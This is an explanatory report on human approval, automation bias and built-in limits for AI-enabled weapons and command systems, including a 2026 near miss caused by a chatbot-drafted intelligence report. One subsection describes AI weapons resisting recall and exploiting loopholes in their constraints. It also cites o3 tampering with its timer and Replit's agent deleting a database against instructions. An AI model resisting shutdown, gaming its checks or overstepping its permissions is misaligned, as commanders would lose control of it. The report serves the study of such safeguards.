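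Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have applied to every false alarm. If the fault had produced 1,400 missiles, as on NORAD's screens in 1979, it would have looked exactly like the attack his training had described. Petrov was also not the last safeguard. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in saying this, but the claim fits Podvig's description of a cautious Soviet procedure.

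Petrov said he had a funny feeling in his gut. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from relying on such feelings, which they need to spot rare exceptions.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American armed forces warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed on CNN on 18 September that the report was wrong and that an analyst had prepared it with a chatbot (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

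Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command used AI twice. The analyst first gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as an official intelligence report and sent it out.

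The formatting may have done as much damage as the original mistake. Readers have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the same answer in an official format looks like the work of trained people who have checked their sources. The officers who received it had the authority to refuse the operation, but they had no obvious reason to.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that long before AI, the military had bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from or explain how uncertain it was. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

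Nobody has publicly explained how officials caught the error. The safeguard worked, though late, if a rule required someone to check the evidence before troops boarded a Chinese ship, but it very nearly failed if the check happened only because one officer became curious. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. US Central Command did not immediately answer questions about the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

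Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also want to know whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting have gone undisclosed.

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and an earlier case gives some reason to be cautious about it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. American intelligence had made this mistake without a chatbot, and it led to a bitter diplomatic row but not a war. However, the two governments had agreed to that search, and landing armed troops on the ship without permission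 would have been much more dangerous.

A cargo ship covers perhaps 30 kilometres in an hour, so officials could find the mistake very late and still have time to call off the operation. An air defence crew that learned just as late that a missile report was false would probably have already launched the interceptor.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has set itself the goal of making 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University of how the corps used the Maven targeting software. The goal was for choosing and dismissing targets, and it does not show how quickly anyone approved strikes in Iran.

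The figure of 3.6 seconds also depends on one person making every decision. Probasco reports that about 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 split 1,000 decisions equally over an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each. This is close to the pace a targeting officer described to Bloomberg in 2024, when he summed up his work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He said that with Maven he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, up from 30, which cut the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds.

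Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. According to GZERO Media (2026), she thinks the military is gradually losing the ability to cross-check targets, even though commanders still make the final decision. More than 179 streams of data now feed the system, far more than any commander could look through.

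| Pace | Time per target with one reviewer | Reviewers needed at any moment to give each target ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 7 |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 35 |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 167 |

An army can give every target ten minutes of human attention at any of these speeds if it assigns enough people. But commanders buy such software partly to save staff, and keeping 167 reviewers working at once would cancel much of that saving.

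More than 1,000 targets were struck on the first day of the Iran war. A single reviewer checking them all that day would have had less than a minute and a half for each. The real reviewers may have had far longer, since planners can prepare fixed targets months before a war. Semafor describes the naval compound at Minab as one such target. Other targets probably got less attention, because the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, according to Air Force Times.

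Extra time might not have helped at Minab, where staff had years to correct the school's entry and did not. It would not help much with the list of 40 launcher sites either, unless the officer could also see the original order.

### Refusing an order

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and eventually discharged him. His superiors thought launch officers did not need to know. The Air Force had a reason to discourage such questions, because a nuclear deterrent depends on crews who will carry out a valid order quickly. But it was also discouraging the kind of doubt that people admire in Petrov.

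Requiring two crews to approve a launch makes an accidental launch less likely, but it does not give every crew a veto. If one of the five crews controlling a Minuteman squadron refused to turn its keys, two of the others could still launch.

Many people in the chain of command have the authority to refuse but rarely use it. The Patriot crews of 2003 could have held fire, but they had been trained to trust the system. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. Intelligence staff knew that about one in ten of the people marked had little or no connection to Hamas.

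The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If *+972*'s sources are right, though, the check confirmed only that the target was male, so it could catch almost none of the software's mistakes.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and students. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students monitored the instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that usually announced when something needed attention but sometimes failed to. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it.

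In the experiment closest to missile defence, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some could reconsider after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among people who knew the most.

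If soldiers behave in the same way, a short course on AI could make them worse at checking it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a curriculum to teach national security staff about AI's capabilities and limitations. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that its length and depth will matter a good deal. However, their study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not test the effect of taking a course.

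Expertise in the task also gives only partial protection. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when its suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

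In two experiments published in 2024, with more than 500 participants in all, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill. They first showed participants images of what a drone strike does to civilians, to make them take the task seriously. Participants then looked briefly at pictures and decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, after which a robot gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds well over half the time.

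Newer experiments have used chatbots. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) discusses a Wharton business school study of what Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. People also became more confident after using it, even when its answers were wrong. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their scores but did not remove the effect.

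The same article quotes a Princeton study by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, who had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. Talking to an ordinary chatbot made participants more confident without bringing them closer to the rule. The chatbot tended to give them examples that fitted what they already believed. People who received random examples that obeyed the rule discovered it about five times as often. An analyst who already suspects that a ship is carrying nuclear parts could be misled in the same way, although nobody has said that this happened in the spring of 2026.

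Few of these participants were soldiers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The stakes in a real command post might make people more careful, but they would also add fear and fatigue. Still, the results are consistent enough to rule out the assumption that a human approver will reliably notice the machine's mistakes.

### When the machine is nearly always right

When software makes fewer mistakes, people checking its work can miss a larger share of those that remain. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for tools, a task similar to screening airport luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

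Suppose reviewers of 10,000 proposed targets miss errors at the same rates. If one target in ten is wrong, there are 1,000 errors and the reviewers miss 16% of them, or 160. If, with better software, only one in a hundred is wrong, there are 100 errors and they miss 30%, or 30. The software makes a tenth as many errors, but the number of wrong attacks falls only to about a fifth.

The better software is still a large improvement, and a commander would be right to want it. But the remaining errors may be the strangest ones. An order that covers a whole country by mistake might appear once in several years, after the reviewer has approved thousands of sound target lists.

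### Making approval worth having

Keating argues that having a human in the loop does not remove the dangers of AI-enabled weapons, because the people who use them may be a bigger risk than the weapons themselves. Other critics think a weak approval step can be worse than none, since it reassures everybody and gives investigators somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes this blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

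Defenders of human approval mostly accept the evidence against it but say that armed forces can do it better. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 Georgetown report, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which does similar work. They argue that the two services developed different habits, and that the Navy kept its crews more closely involved in deciding what the machine should do. Those habits did not stop the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

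Researchers agree less about whether training helps. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a widely cited 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Some later training programmes have reduced it, usually by letting people experience the machine's failures rather than only warning them. The Patriot crews had spent little training time on false alarms, so this approach is a plausible remedy for them.

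Showing people how uncertain the machine is can also help. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 pilots flew a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who saw a continuously updated measure of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were quicker to abandon advice that wasn't working. This depends on the measure being accurate, and the confidence level that Petrov's computer displayed was wrong.

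Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs of this kind on 199 people in 2021. The designs reduced overreliance on bad advice more than explaining the machine's reasoning did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An officer could similarly have to enter the number of sites an order should cover before the list appears. An officer who had just entered 1 would find it hard to overlook that the list contained 40 sites.

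Such steps take effort, so they suit a few important decisions better than a thousand an hour. A commander could let software handle routine choices under rules approved in advance, and save careful review for attacks on new kinds of target, unusually long target lists or anything near a city. This seems to be the best case for human approval. But somebody has to define "unusual" beforehand, and a mistake in that definition would let a dangerous order go through without review.

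Human approval helps little when an air defence crew has ten seconds to decide. Most of the useful human judgement has to come earlier, when somebody chooses the system's operating mode and writes its rules.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration said the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar statements. At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons.

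It was useful for two rivals to say that in public, and China had not said it before. But they said it in a statement after a meeting, not in a treaty, and neither government can inspect the other's command software to check whether it is true.

The US Congress took a similar position in December 2024, when it declared in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill to prohibit federal funding for an autonomous nuclear launch never passed.

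In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, which cancelled National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's policy on military and intelligence uses of AI, along with its guidance. That guidance had forbidden government agencies to use AI to remove a human from the loop in nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though a promised classified annex might. The 2024 act was not repealed, because only Congress can do that.

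NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, by which it means that someone can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It leaves responsibility with commanders and agency heads. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that Congress should write the main safeguards into law so they do not depend on the executive alone.

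The Senate's version of the next defence bill would go further by forbidding the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but it doesn't define those levels. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly is meant to keep people in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, but the bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

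The United Nations General Assembly has also passed non-binding resolutions. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons. A resolution in late 2025 dealt with the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. More than 110 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia did not.

### What the promises leave out

The nuclear promises don't cover conventional missile defence, so the accident in the Bering Strait story could happen without either country breaking them.

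The rules for conventional weapons are looser. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares allies' wording. The United States asks for systems that allow "appropriate" levels of human judgement, Britain for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. "Appropriate" sets no minimum time for review and does not require the reviewer to have any independent information. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because the word has to cover both a planned strike and a gun that has seconds to stop a missile.

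The promises also deal mainly with the final decision, but an error can enter long before that. In the case of the Chinese ship, people wrote the question and sent out the report, and officers planned the operation, so a strict rule against letting AI order an attack would have changed nothing. The Biden administration's wording came closer to addressing the problem because it covered actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out, but it applied only to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

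In their letter, the three senators asked for standards to ensure that no intelligence report is sent out with AI-generated errors, particularly if it could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country. No standard can guarantee that, just as none can rule out human error. A more modest rule would require each report to show which statements came from a chatbot and what evidence supports them. The officers preparing to board the ship would then have known that the claim about its cargo needed checking before the aircraft took off.

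## Limits built into weapons and command systems

Engineers can build limits into a weapon or the software that commands it. If the software cannot fire more than two missiles on one order, for example, that limit holds even when an officer has misread the order and approved it. But such limits stop only the mistakes their designers foresaw, and most make a weapon slower or harder to use in a real attack.

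### Caps, boundaries and expiry times

A cap limits how many weapons one order can release. A geographic boundary is an area on a map, and the software rejects any target outside it. Crews can also program a boundary into some weapons. For example, they can set the British Brimstone missile to start searching only when it reaches a chosen area, and to destroy itself if it finds no target there.

The invented order against one launcher, which grew to 40 sites, called for two missiles per site. A cap and a boundary would have reduced the largest possible attack:

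| Limits in force | Most sites attacked | Most missiles fired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 |
| Ten-kilometre boundary | 2 | 4 |
| Cap of two missiles | 1, anywhere in the country | 2 |
| Both | 1, within ten kilometres | 2 |

A cap does not help the program choose the right site. If the program attacked the first site in a randomly ordered list, it would have a 39 in 40 chance of hitting the wrong one and a 30% chance of hitting a city. Refusing the whole order would be safer, because an order for two missiles that matches 40 sites is almost certainly wrong.

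Software can also bypass a cap by accident. If a program split the list into 40 orders, one per site, each order would stay within the cap, but together they would fire 80 missiles. A separate limit on the total number of missiles fired in an hour would prevent this. Empty fields should mean "none", not "any", so that the attack stops if a number is lost in a transfer.

A boundary on where weapons may strike fails if it is centred on the wrong point. Near Kandahar in 2001, an air controller mistakenly read out his own coordinates instead of the target's. A boundary drawn automatically around those coordinates would have enclosed his own unit and allowed the bomb to be dropped there.

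An order also needs an expiry time, because targets move. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can leave a ten-kilometre boundary in 15 minutes. After half an hour it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. But a cruise missile may need 20 minutes to fly 300 kilometres, so a 15-minute limit rules out targets that far away.

Expiry times work well against forgotten rules, such as the Aegis settings for open ocean that stay in force when the ship sails under an airline route. Expiry times would not have stopped the attack on 40 sites if the missiles were ready and launched within minutes.

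All these limits hamper defence more than attack. A battery facing 30 missiles may have to fire 60 interceptors very quickly, and a cap of two would make it useless. If its authority to fire expires while it is out of contact with headquarters, the base it protects has no defence. Strike weapons seldom need to be fired so quickly and, unlike interceptors, can hit cities, so it makes sense to cap them tightly and set looser limits on interceptors.

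### Reading the order back

Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions so that the controllers can catch mistakes. A targeting program could do the same before it acts: "Attack 40 sites across the whole country with 80 missiles. Twelve of the sites are in cities. This order does not expire." Somebody would still have to notice the problem, but that is much easier in this form than in a list of coordinates.

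The description of the order has to come from the version the last program stored. An earlier program's copy would still contain the launch number and look correct, even if the final version had lost it. A language model asked to summarise the order might work from the officer's original request and describe what the officer wanted instead of what the missiles would do. A fixed sentence with blanks filled in from the stored fields avoids this.

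Reading an instruction back does not always prevent a misunderstanding. At Tenerife in 1977, the crew of a KLM airliner repeated their route clearance and added that they were taking off. The controller answered "OK" and then told them to wait, but another radio call blocked the rest of the message. The KLM aircraft hit a Pan Am jet on the runway, killing 583 people.

This adds a few seconds, which is trivial before a cruise missile strike but may be too long for a Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide.

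### Separating defence from strike weapons

Missile-defence software cannot attack a city by itself if it has no means of firing a strike weapon. It could report a launch point to strike planners, and a separate program, on a different network and with its own keys, could create the firing order.

Engineers can enforce this kind of separation even between programs on one computer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea on an unmanned Boeing helicopter in the 2010s. The agency gave professional hackers control of one part of the software, but they could not break out of it to reach the flight controls. The code that kept the programs apart was small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it worked.

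But separation does not stop bad information from passing between systems. In the example of the 40 sites, there were already two programs, and the error arose when one passed the order to the other. Separation also does not prevent an opponent from mistaking an interceptor for a nuclear missile.

Relying on people to carry information between systems is slow, and a mobile launcher may drive away in the meantime. Partly for this reason, the Pentagon is connecting more of its networks. Fujimoto and Benz report that integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of the five lines of effort in its plan for joint command. Better connections could help a president discover that a warning is false. They could also spread an error to more systems, depending on whether the links carry only reports or orders as well.

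### Why checks must be independent

A second sensor of a different kind can catch an identification error. A satellite watching from another direction would probably not have seen the reflection that caused Petrov's false alarm, and Soviet engineers reportedly began comparing the two views afterwards. A second sensor would not have helped with the 40 launcher sites, because all of them were real.

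Requiring two sensors to agree also makes a defence miss more real attacks. If each sensor detects 95 of every 100 missiles, and their misses are unrelated, both will detect about 90. An enemy could disable the defence by jamming one sensor.

The benefit depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes, as it did with the two officers launching a Minuteman. If each check misses one error in 1,000 and they are independent, both miss only one in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the second check simply repeats the first one's mistake, perhaps because both use the same database. The chance that both miss becomes:

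0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

That is about one in 10,000, or 100 times worse than the figure for independent checks. Improving the second check barely helps unless it also becomes more independent:

| Errors the second check misses by itself | Chance it repeats the first check's mistake | Errors both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
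| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Most versions were very reliable. But in a million tests, there were 1,255 in which at least two versions failed, far more than chance would explain, and in a couple of tests eight versions failed. Different people had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

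Two officers who check a targeting order against the same database are therefore a weak safeguard. The public information added to Maven after Minab should make the second officer's check more independent.

### Stopping a missile after launch

Test missiles usually carry explosive charges so that a safety officer can destroy them if they go off course. American nuclear missiles on alert carry no such charges, because an enemy who obtained the destruct code could destroy the force in flight. This means nobody can recall or destroy one of these missiles after a mistaken launch.

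Crews can redirect some conventional strike weapons after launch. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles, for example, can receive a new target in flight over a satellite link. If someone noticed the list of 40 sites ten minutes into a 20-minute flight, the crew might be able to divert all 80 missiles to empty ground.

Designers have to decide what a missile should do if it loses its link to the crew. If it destroys itself, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, the crew may be unable to stop it when they most need to.

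Aborting an interceptor after launch is too late to prevent some of the dangers. A Patriot interceptor flies so briefly that the crew has little time to learn of a mistake. On longer flights, an opponent's radar will already have detected the launch by the time of an abort. If an interceptor from Alaska missed and then blew itself up, its pieces would keep travelling towards Russia.

### Nuclear locks

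Many American nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American weapons in Europe, many of which were at allied bases. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes are entered.

A code lock keeps a thief or a rogue crew from using a weapon and makes some technical faults less dangerous, but it does not stop a mistaken order from the proper authority, because the people who send the order also send the code.

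Armed forces have often resisted locks because they feared the code would not arrive in a war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman code to eight zeros for years. The Air Force later denied this to Congress. British submarine crews can still fire their missiles without a code from London, because a surprise attack might destroy the people who would send it.

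Other devices guard against accidents rather than people. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of its arming sequence, because the break-up pulled out the same pins that a deliberate release would have. The accident defeated several safeguards that had seemed independent in the design. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

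Newer American weapons need a particular pattern of electrical pulses that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. They also have sensors that check for the conditions of a real flight, such as acceleration. Unlike codes, these devices barely reduce readiness, because a proper launch produces the right conditions anyway. For the same reason, they would not stop a weapon launched by mistake.

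### Missiles aimed at the ocean

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their countries would no longer keep long-range nuclear missiles aimed at each other in day-to-day operation. The United States gave its Minuteman missiles default targets in the open ocean. If a technical fault launched one, its warhead should land in the sea.

This safeguard is easy to adopt and has an obvious benefit, but it covers only launches in which nobody has chosen a target. A launch under the war plan would replace the default target, even if leaders had ordered it because of a false alarm. Blair wrote that crews in both countries could restore the wartime targets within seconds, and that a Russian missile launched without a target would revert to its wartime one. Neither country can check the other's settings.

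An ocean target also would not help during the first minutes of an accidental launch. Russian officers would see a nuclear missile rising from the American plains but not know where it was going until their sensors had tracked it for a while.

The five main nuclear powers said in January 2022 that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at each other or at any other state. The same principle would work for conventional strike weapons if their empty target fields defaulted to a point at sea.

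### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a small program that checks a complicated one and can override it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complicated program proposes an action, and the monitor calculates whether it could take the system outside safe limits. If so, a simple backup program takes control. Engineers then need to prove the safety of only the monitor and the backup.

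The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014. Monitoring software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had passed out. The software overrules a human pilot, but it could overrule an AI pilot in the same way.

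A monitor for a strike weapon could be a very simple program that checks, before each shot, that the target is inside the boundary, that the order has not expired, that the shot would not exceed the cap and that no field is empty. Engineers could prove that a program this small never approves a shot that breaks those rules. Nobody has a comparable proof about which targets a large language model will choose.

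The proof applies only to the numbers the monitor receives. If interference creates a false missile track inside the boundary, the monitor will approve the shot. It will also enforce the cap exactly as set, even if the cap was badly chosen.

An F-16 about to hit the ground can climb to safety, but a missile defence system has no equally safe fallback, because holding fire may let a missile hit a town. A monitor suits strike weapons better, because for them holding fire is nearly always the safer error.

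#### Could an AI get round the limits?

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that rules and stop buttons may not contain an AI-controlled weapon, because it might find loopholes in its constraints or resist being shut down. In one of their scenarios, commanders try to recall a system told to "defend at all costs", but it treats the recall as contrary to its objective and continues.

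These cases are imagined, but two real incidents give the worry some support. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the timer measuring its work, and Replit's coding agent deleted a database against instructions. In both cases, the AI had access to what it was supposed to leave alone. A monitor that runs on a separate computer and physically controls the firing circuit would be much harder for an AI to interfere with.

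A better objection is that a weapon could exploit loopholes in these limits. In another of Colijn and Podar's scenarios, a weapon learns to attack bridges and power plants because this weakens the enemy. It could do that inside a boundary, before an expiry time and under a cap. Only a limit on the kinds of target would stop it, and only if the target files labelled these sites correctly.

#### Research on guarantees

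DARPA's AI Quantified programme, announced in 2024, aims to develop mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do, both on particular problems and on whole classes of problems. An earlier DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, studied ways to monitor machines that learn.

In a June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, President Trump told agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control. He also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying AI within 120 days and, if Congress funds it, a range for testing national security AI. The memorandum's definition of "robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was built for. Many of the accidents with air defences happened outside those conditions.

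The memorandum is also meant to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or secretly altering AI systems on which American forces depend. The military has a good reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a war. But it means the Pentagon will have to choose and maintain most of the limits on its AI weapons itself.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rules on these limits are in Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a system will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and other relevant constraints, consistent with what its commanders and operators intend. A system that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

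The Department of Defense's 2012 version had the same rule for time but not for area. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version and later wrote about flash wars, compared the two in notes published by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute. He pointed out that the newer version added the limit on area but replaced the requirement to "ensure" these results with the softer "provide sufficient confidence".

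The directive does not cap the number of targets. It leaves the time and area to the commander, so an order covering a whole country for a month could comply if the commander intended that. In the example of the 40 sites, the officer intended much less, so a system that struck them all would violate the directive. But the system could comply only if someone had stored the officer's intention in a form it could use.

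#### Types and groups of targets

The directive would also have helped by allowing a semi-autonomous weapon to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group but a particular model of tank does not, so "every type K launcher" would be too broad.

Tan points out that the boundary of a group is still vague. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

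The directive also does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only produces target lists may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. With that change, the rules would cover the stage at which the order for one launcher went wrong.

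#### Exemptions for defensive systems

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, but many missile defences are exempt. The exemption covers systems that operators supervise, that fire at equipment rather than people, and that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or very large attacks. The weapon can be away from the base it defends, as long as a network connects them.

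This exempts such systems from the senior review, but not from the rules on time, area and human judgement. The exemption also depends on how the military uses them. If commanders wanted a defence system to attack launchers on the ground by itself, it would no longer be intercepting an attack, so it would need the review.

The exemption was written for "local defense", a term that fits a ship or an airbase but less clearly fits orbital interceptors protecting a continent. If Golden Dome's designers relied on the exemption, the system could avoid a review that a small armed drone would have to pass.

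The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

Two less prominent requirements are directly relevant to the 2003 Patriot accident, in which an order to ready the launchers made them fire. Controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. Engineers must also test any new operating state, and may have to retest the whole system if they change how it moves between states.

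#### The 2026 revision

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the rules every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect American troops and allies if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the effect of any change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the existing directive or to which weapons.

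An annual review is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also lets officials loosen a limit as easily as they tightened it in 2023. The Senate's draft defence bill would put some limits into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets.

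The bill would also create a collection of reports on failures and near misses, which could show when supposedly independent safeguards fail together. But it would give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, and that year's budget request would have cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Proposed international limits

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed binding rules for autonomous weapons. It wanted to ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand or predict, and weapons that target people. For all others it proposed limits on:

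- the types of target, such as only objects that are military by nature
- how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- the situations in which it operates, such as only where there are no civilians

A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles at sea could meet most of these conditions. Attacking the 40 sites would break the limits on area and scale, and attacking the 12 sites in cities would break the limit on civilians. A limit on types of target would not stop the attack, because a missile launcher is a military object wherever it is parked. But the rules might not apply if a person had approved the list of targets, since the weapons would then arguably not be autonomous.

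#### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 and to tighten the rules on mines in 1996. They make decisions by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report describes possible elements of an agreement but does not decide whether the agreement should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) explains that the report affirms the need for human judgement and control and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with international law.

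Russia, the United States and some other countries insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or their predictability, reliability and traceability. Those cuts matter because a built-in limit, such as a cap or a monitor, is part of a weapon's design, and rules that apply only to the weapon's use come too late to require one.

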